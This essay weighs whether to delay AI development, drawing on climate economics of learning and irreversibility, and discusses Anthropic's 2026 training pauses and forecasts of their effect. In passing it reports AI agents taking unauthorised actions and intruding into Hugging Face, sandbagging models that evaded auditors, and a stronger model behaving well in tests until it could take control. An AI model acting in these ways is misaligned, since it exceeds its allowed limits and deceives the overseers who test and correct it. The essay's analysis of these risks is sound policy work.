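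Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental Irreversibilities in Stock Externalities*, adds that a pollutant's persistence is a reason for extra caution today only if people may later want to remove it faster than they can. Otherwise, they can make up for emitting too much now by emitting less later.

The invented technology shows how the two work against each other. Suppose people can buy safety equipment that makes any mistake correctable. If they buy it and start now, they get 16 minus its price. If they wait and learn the truth, they get 9 and need no equipment. Buying it now is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than 7, because nine times out of ten the technology is safe and the money is wasted. If waiting would teach them nothing, it would be worth paying up to 16.

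Friedman argues in *Climate* that uncertainty is a reason not to act immediately if it will shrink over time. Friedman adds that people have been announcing last chances to act for thirty years, often by treating an arbitrary temperature such as 2°C as the end of the world. But William Nordhaus, the economist who developed the DICE model, holds that uncertainty about the climate strengthens the case for acting now, according to a review of his book *The Climate Casino* in The New York Review of Books.

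Both positions are consistent with the arithmetic. Friedman's position holds if uncertainty shrinks quickly and emissions do little lasting damage in the meantime. Past false deadlines are not evidence for or against either condition.

### Slow learning and slow correction in the climate

Martin Weitzman doubted that people could wait to see how bad climate change would be and then change course. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), he accepted that "wait and see" could sensibly be part of the strategy for a pollutant such as sulphur dioxide, which soon leaves the air. But carbon dioxide stays much longer. After a century without emissions, about 70% of the excess over the pre-industrial level would remain, and after a thousand years about 40%. From a peak of 800 parts per million, the concentration would fall to about 650 after a century and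 500 after a millennium.

These figures give more reason to doubt that warming can be reversed than that it can be stopped. Below about 2°C, warming would roughly stop in most models, but only once people had replaced most of the world's energy supply. Above 2°C, it may continue even after that.

Weitzman was also pessimistic about learning. He compared two probability distributions for climate sensitivity, both with a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of exceeding 4.5°C:

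| Climate sensitivity above | Thin-tailed distribution | Fat-tailed distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 2% | 6% |
| 10°C | Less than one in a million | 1.4% |

Thin-tailed and fat-tailed probability distributions differ most for values far outside anything people have observed, so better data on ordinary warming would do little to show which is right. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argues that the tail stays fat even after people update their estimates with new evidence.

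Kelly and Tan (2013) are somewhat more hopeful in *Learning and Climate Feedbacks*. They also find that learning is slow overall, but that the probability in the fat tail shrinks as evidence accumulates. Weitzman (2012) grants in *A Precautionary Tale of Uncertain Tail Fattening* that extreme warming would take very long to arrive, so there may be time for some of this learning.

Weitzman's "dismal theorem" holds that under certain assumptions the expected loss from a catastrophe has no upper limit, which would prevent economists from weighing the costs and benefits of climate policy in the usual way. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that the assumptions are very strong. One of them is that people's loss of well-being grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. A society that reasoned this way would pay $10 trillion to deflect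 an asteroid, however small the chance that it would hit.

Nordhaus also points out that the theorem does not include policies. If nobody could deflect the asteroid, the expected loss would be enormous, but it would not affect what anyone should do.

Weitzman accepts that no society would pay an infinite amount, but he thinks the real problem is that any finite limit is arbitrary. In a rough example, he assumes that 10°C of warming would end humanity, and that it has a 1 in 20 chance of happening if greenhouse gases reach the equivalent of 800 parts per million of carbon dioxide. From what Americans pay to avoid small risks of death, he calculates that each person should give up about ten years' income to avoid this risk. He calls the calculation seriously flawed and intends it only to show how hard it is to set a limit.

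Nordhaus's criticism of the theorem seems right, but it doesn't settle whether people could correct a mistake in time. It lets economists keep comparing policies, including the gradual ones that most earlier studies recommended, which start with modest emissions cuts and make stricter ones later. Weitzman notes that such policies typically let carbon dioxide approach 700 parts per million. A government that follows a gradual policy is relying on its successors to tighten it quickly if climate change proves worse than expected, and the political record since 1979 gives little reason to expect that they would.

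### Learning only by use

People learn about some harms only by letting them begin. Gerlagh and Liski (2016) study how this affects the best price for carbon emissions. As long as warming has been too slight to reveal the long-run damage, the price should rise faster than the economy grows. Once warming has gone far enough that a disaster could have struck, but none has, the price should rise more slowly.

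Collingridge's dilemma is a general form of the problem. In the invented example, using the technology makes people more likely to learn the truth but less likely to be able to correct the mistake. Neither waiting without using it nor adopting it everywhere lets them do both.

A small trial may be a way out. Suppose people can't correct the mistake and learn nothing unless they use the technology, so they try it at a tenth of full scale in the first period. If it is safe, they gain 1 and then 10. If it is harmful, they lose 30 and stop. The trial is worth

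0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 30 = 6.9,

which is better than starting at full scale (−12) or never starting (0). But this assumes that a small trial can do only a small amount of harm. If it can cause the full loss of 300, it is worth 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 300 = −20.1, and people should not run it.

### Evidence that may come too late for AI

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that AI smarter than humans will kill everyone at about 50%. Irving is chief scientist at the organisation Resolution and previously held that post at the UK AI Security Institute. His estimate, which he does not claim is precise, reflects several basic disagreements about AI that he expects to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course. He therefore wants developers to pause now, and thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the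 outcome.

Even if Irving is right about the timing of the evidence, a pause makes sense only if people would learn something useful during it and its downsides would be smaller than the risk it removes. People have raised serious objections to all three claims.

The best reply to Irving's claim about timing is that developers can release AI gradually and learn from small failures. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within a week, and after the later intrusion into Hugging Face, it extended its monitoring and cut its detection time from days to minutes. These corrections did not require settling a theoretical dispute about AI first.

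Gradual release works as long as failures stay small, as in the trial that loses 30. It is much less useful against a permanent loss of control, because a model too weak to take control gives people little evidence about what a stronger one would do. The stronger model may also behave well in every test until it has a real chance to take control. Irving's claim therefore seems right for the worst outcomes, which are his subject, but wrong for many lesser ones.

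People can also act on incomplete evidence. They may never agree on how likely a catastrophe is, but they could still agree that a particular AI model is too hard to contain.

### What people would learn during a delay

People learn very little from a delay unless they use it for research. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) describes an urgent need for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. Without such tools, a developer could wait a year and know little more than before. The auditors who looked for sandbagging models, for example, still did worse than chance after an extra 80 hours of work, because they lacked good methods more than they lacked time.

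A harder objection to delay is that research on present models may miss dangerous behaviour that appears only in much more capable ones, which don't exist yet. But researchers still have plenty to learn from the models they have. They often fail to find behaviour that other researchers planted deliberately, and a method that can't find planted behaviour is unlikely to work on a more capable model. A delay would at least let them work on known failures before the models change again.

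People disagree about how long it would take to make the risks of AI very small. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that developers can do so by making the right choices. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks it would take many years of slower progress. In the group's response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that people are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe. If Lifland is right, a delay of a few months would be useful mainly as a step towards a longer one.

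### What a delay would cost

Amodei calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that democracies must not let authoritarian states build advanced AI first, and that AI will bring great benefits and can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

If advanced AI is delayed, people who are ill now may die waiting for a treatment it would have helped to find. A rough calculation shows how much risk a delay has to remove to be worthwhile. Suppose advanced AI would bring the same benefit every year once it is ready, and people discount future benefits by 1% a year. A one-year delay would then lose about 1% of AI's total value. A permanent catastrophe would lose all of it, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about 1 percentage point. At the 6% discount rate that Roe and Bauman used for climate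 damage, a one-year delay would have to lower that probability by nearly 6 points.

The calculation leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to people who have gained nothing from AI, so the real threshold is probably lower. Someone who accepts Irving's 50% could easily believe that a year of research would reduce the risk by a few percentage points, but for someone who starts from 0.1%, no delay could reduce it that much.

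Rivals are a more serious problem, because a company that waits alone loses its lead and may not reduce the risk. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. One reader, RogerDearnaley, comments there that stopping alone is a bad bet if things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops AI quickly and only 60% when somebody else does.

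A company can argue that if it stops alone, a less careful company will take the lead. This is a good argument against stopping alone, but every company can make it. If each one believes it is the most careful, none will stop, and they will all move faster than any of them thinks safe. The argument is therefore also a reason for a joint delay, which would not give a less careful company the lead.

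Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing to China. Amodei also supports coordination with China but relies on it less. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers the worry about China by saying that the United States has other ways to slow China down and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions.

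Much of this disagreement depends on how long it takes to make advanced AI safe. If it takes six months, the United States could use most of its lead for safety work and still be first. If it takes five years, no existing lead is long enough, and only an agreement with China would work.

### Whether the catastrophe is likely at all

Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, reject the fear that AI will destroy humanity, which makes a delay seem worthwhile. They see no basis for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, any time soon. Progress depends on chips, data, model design and other things, any of which could become a bottleneck. Nobody can describe the steps that lead to AGI, and they see no evidence that AI systems will find those steps themselves. They conclude that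 any rational estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity should be minuscule.

They also deny that the Hugging Face intrusion is evidence of danger from AI that disobeys people. In their view, OpenAI is fully responsible because it trained its models to be persistent, removed many safeguards and left the models running for weeks with too little supervision.

If they are right about the probability, the case for waiting fails. In the invented example, where the mistake can't be corrected and waiting would reveal the truth, starting now is better if the probability of harm is below about 3% for a loss of 300. The threshold falls as the loss grows, and for a loss of 30,000 it is about 0.03%.

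Hattiangadi and colleagues do not show that the probability is that low. They give good reasons to doubt any confident forecast of AGI, and they call the claim that it is near "highly uncertain". But a highly uncertain claim does not have a minuscule probability of being true. Their point about bottlenecks is sound, although METR found none at Anthropic. Even if OpenAI is fully responsible for the intrusion, the next company can still make the same mistake with a more capable model.

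They see a larger threat in the race to build AGI, because its energy use could bring irreversible climate change sooner. They expect AI to account for 3% of the world's energy consumption by 2030, with fossil fuels supplying most of the increase. If AI also caused 3% of fossil emissions, it would emit about 1.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which would add about 0.005°C of warming per decade by the IPCC's estimate of warming per tonne. Even at double that share, AI would add only about 0.01°C per decade, while human activity as a whole currently adds about 0.27°C.

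Emissions from the AI race matter, but the danger they add through climate change seems smaller than the danger from AI itself, unless the latter is close to zero. If the race is the problem, slowing it down would help whichever danger is greater.

### What the delays of 2026 buy

Anthropic has already delayed training twice this year. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer, after two incidents that became public in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

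In the more recent delay, which did not follow an incident, Anthropic put off pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) and the security of its weights. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities and let a qualified agency extend it substantially.

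Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of how far each measure would postpone more advanced AI:

| Measure | AI that can do all AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

The six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. All these figures are very uncertain. The figures for the longest wait also rest on two generous assumptions, that it starts in January 2027 and that it covers every small improvement to a model.

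A six-week wait before training causes a delay of only a few days, probably because the rest of the research continues. When training begins, Anthropic can use the better methods its staff found during the wait, and its competitors have kept working. Waiting also delays the use of each new model in developing the next, so the effect accumulates over several generations of models.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. It is for Anthropic, which gives up nearly half its lead if it is three months ahead of the next company. But Anthropic's loss is a poor measure of the benefit to everyone else, who gain 2 to 3 days plus whatever the company achieves in those six weeks. Better security could be the most valuable part of that benefit. Nobody can recall a model's weights once a thief has copied them, so it makes sense to do the security work before the model exists.

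Another reader of StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, asks whether the delay is real or whether Anthropic had finished training some models and was going to use its computers for the next stage anyway. Outsiders can't tell which is true. A third reader, Jacob Young, answers that the statement was so public that someone inside the company would probably report it if it were false.

The 14-day wait is longer than the eight days OpenAI took to detect the intrusion into Hugging Face, but it would not have prevented the intrusion, because those agents were taking a test and not helping with research. The wait mainly gives staff two weeks to find a fault before the model can affect its successor. That is long enough to find a fault that appears in daily use, but much too short for one that appears only after a rare trigger. Even 90 days may not be enough for that kind of fault when auditors lack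 the methods to find it.

A fixed wait also ends on schedule, even if no one has learned anything. Amodei's proposal could avoid this, since the agency could hold back a model until evaluators had answered particular questions about it. But officials would have to decide when the answers were good enough. Lifland supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, but expects disputed decisions to be unavoidable while the science of measuring AI risk is so weak. He would rather limit the computing power companies may use for AI research, a rule officials could enforce without first agreeing on how dangerous a model is.
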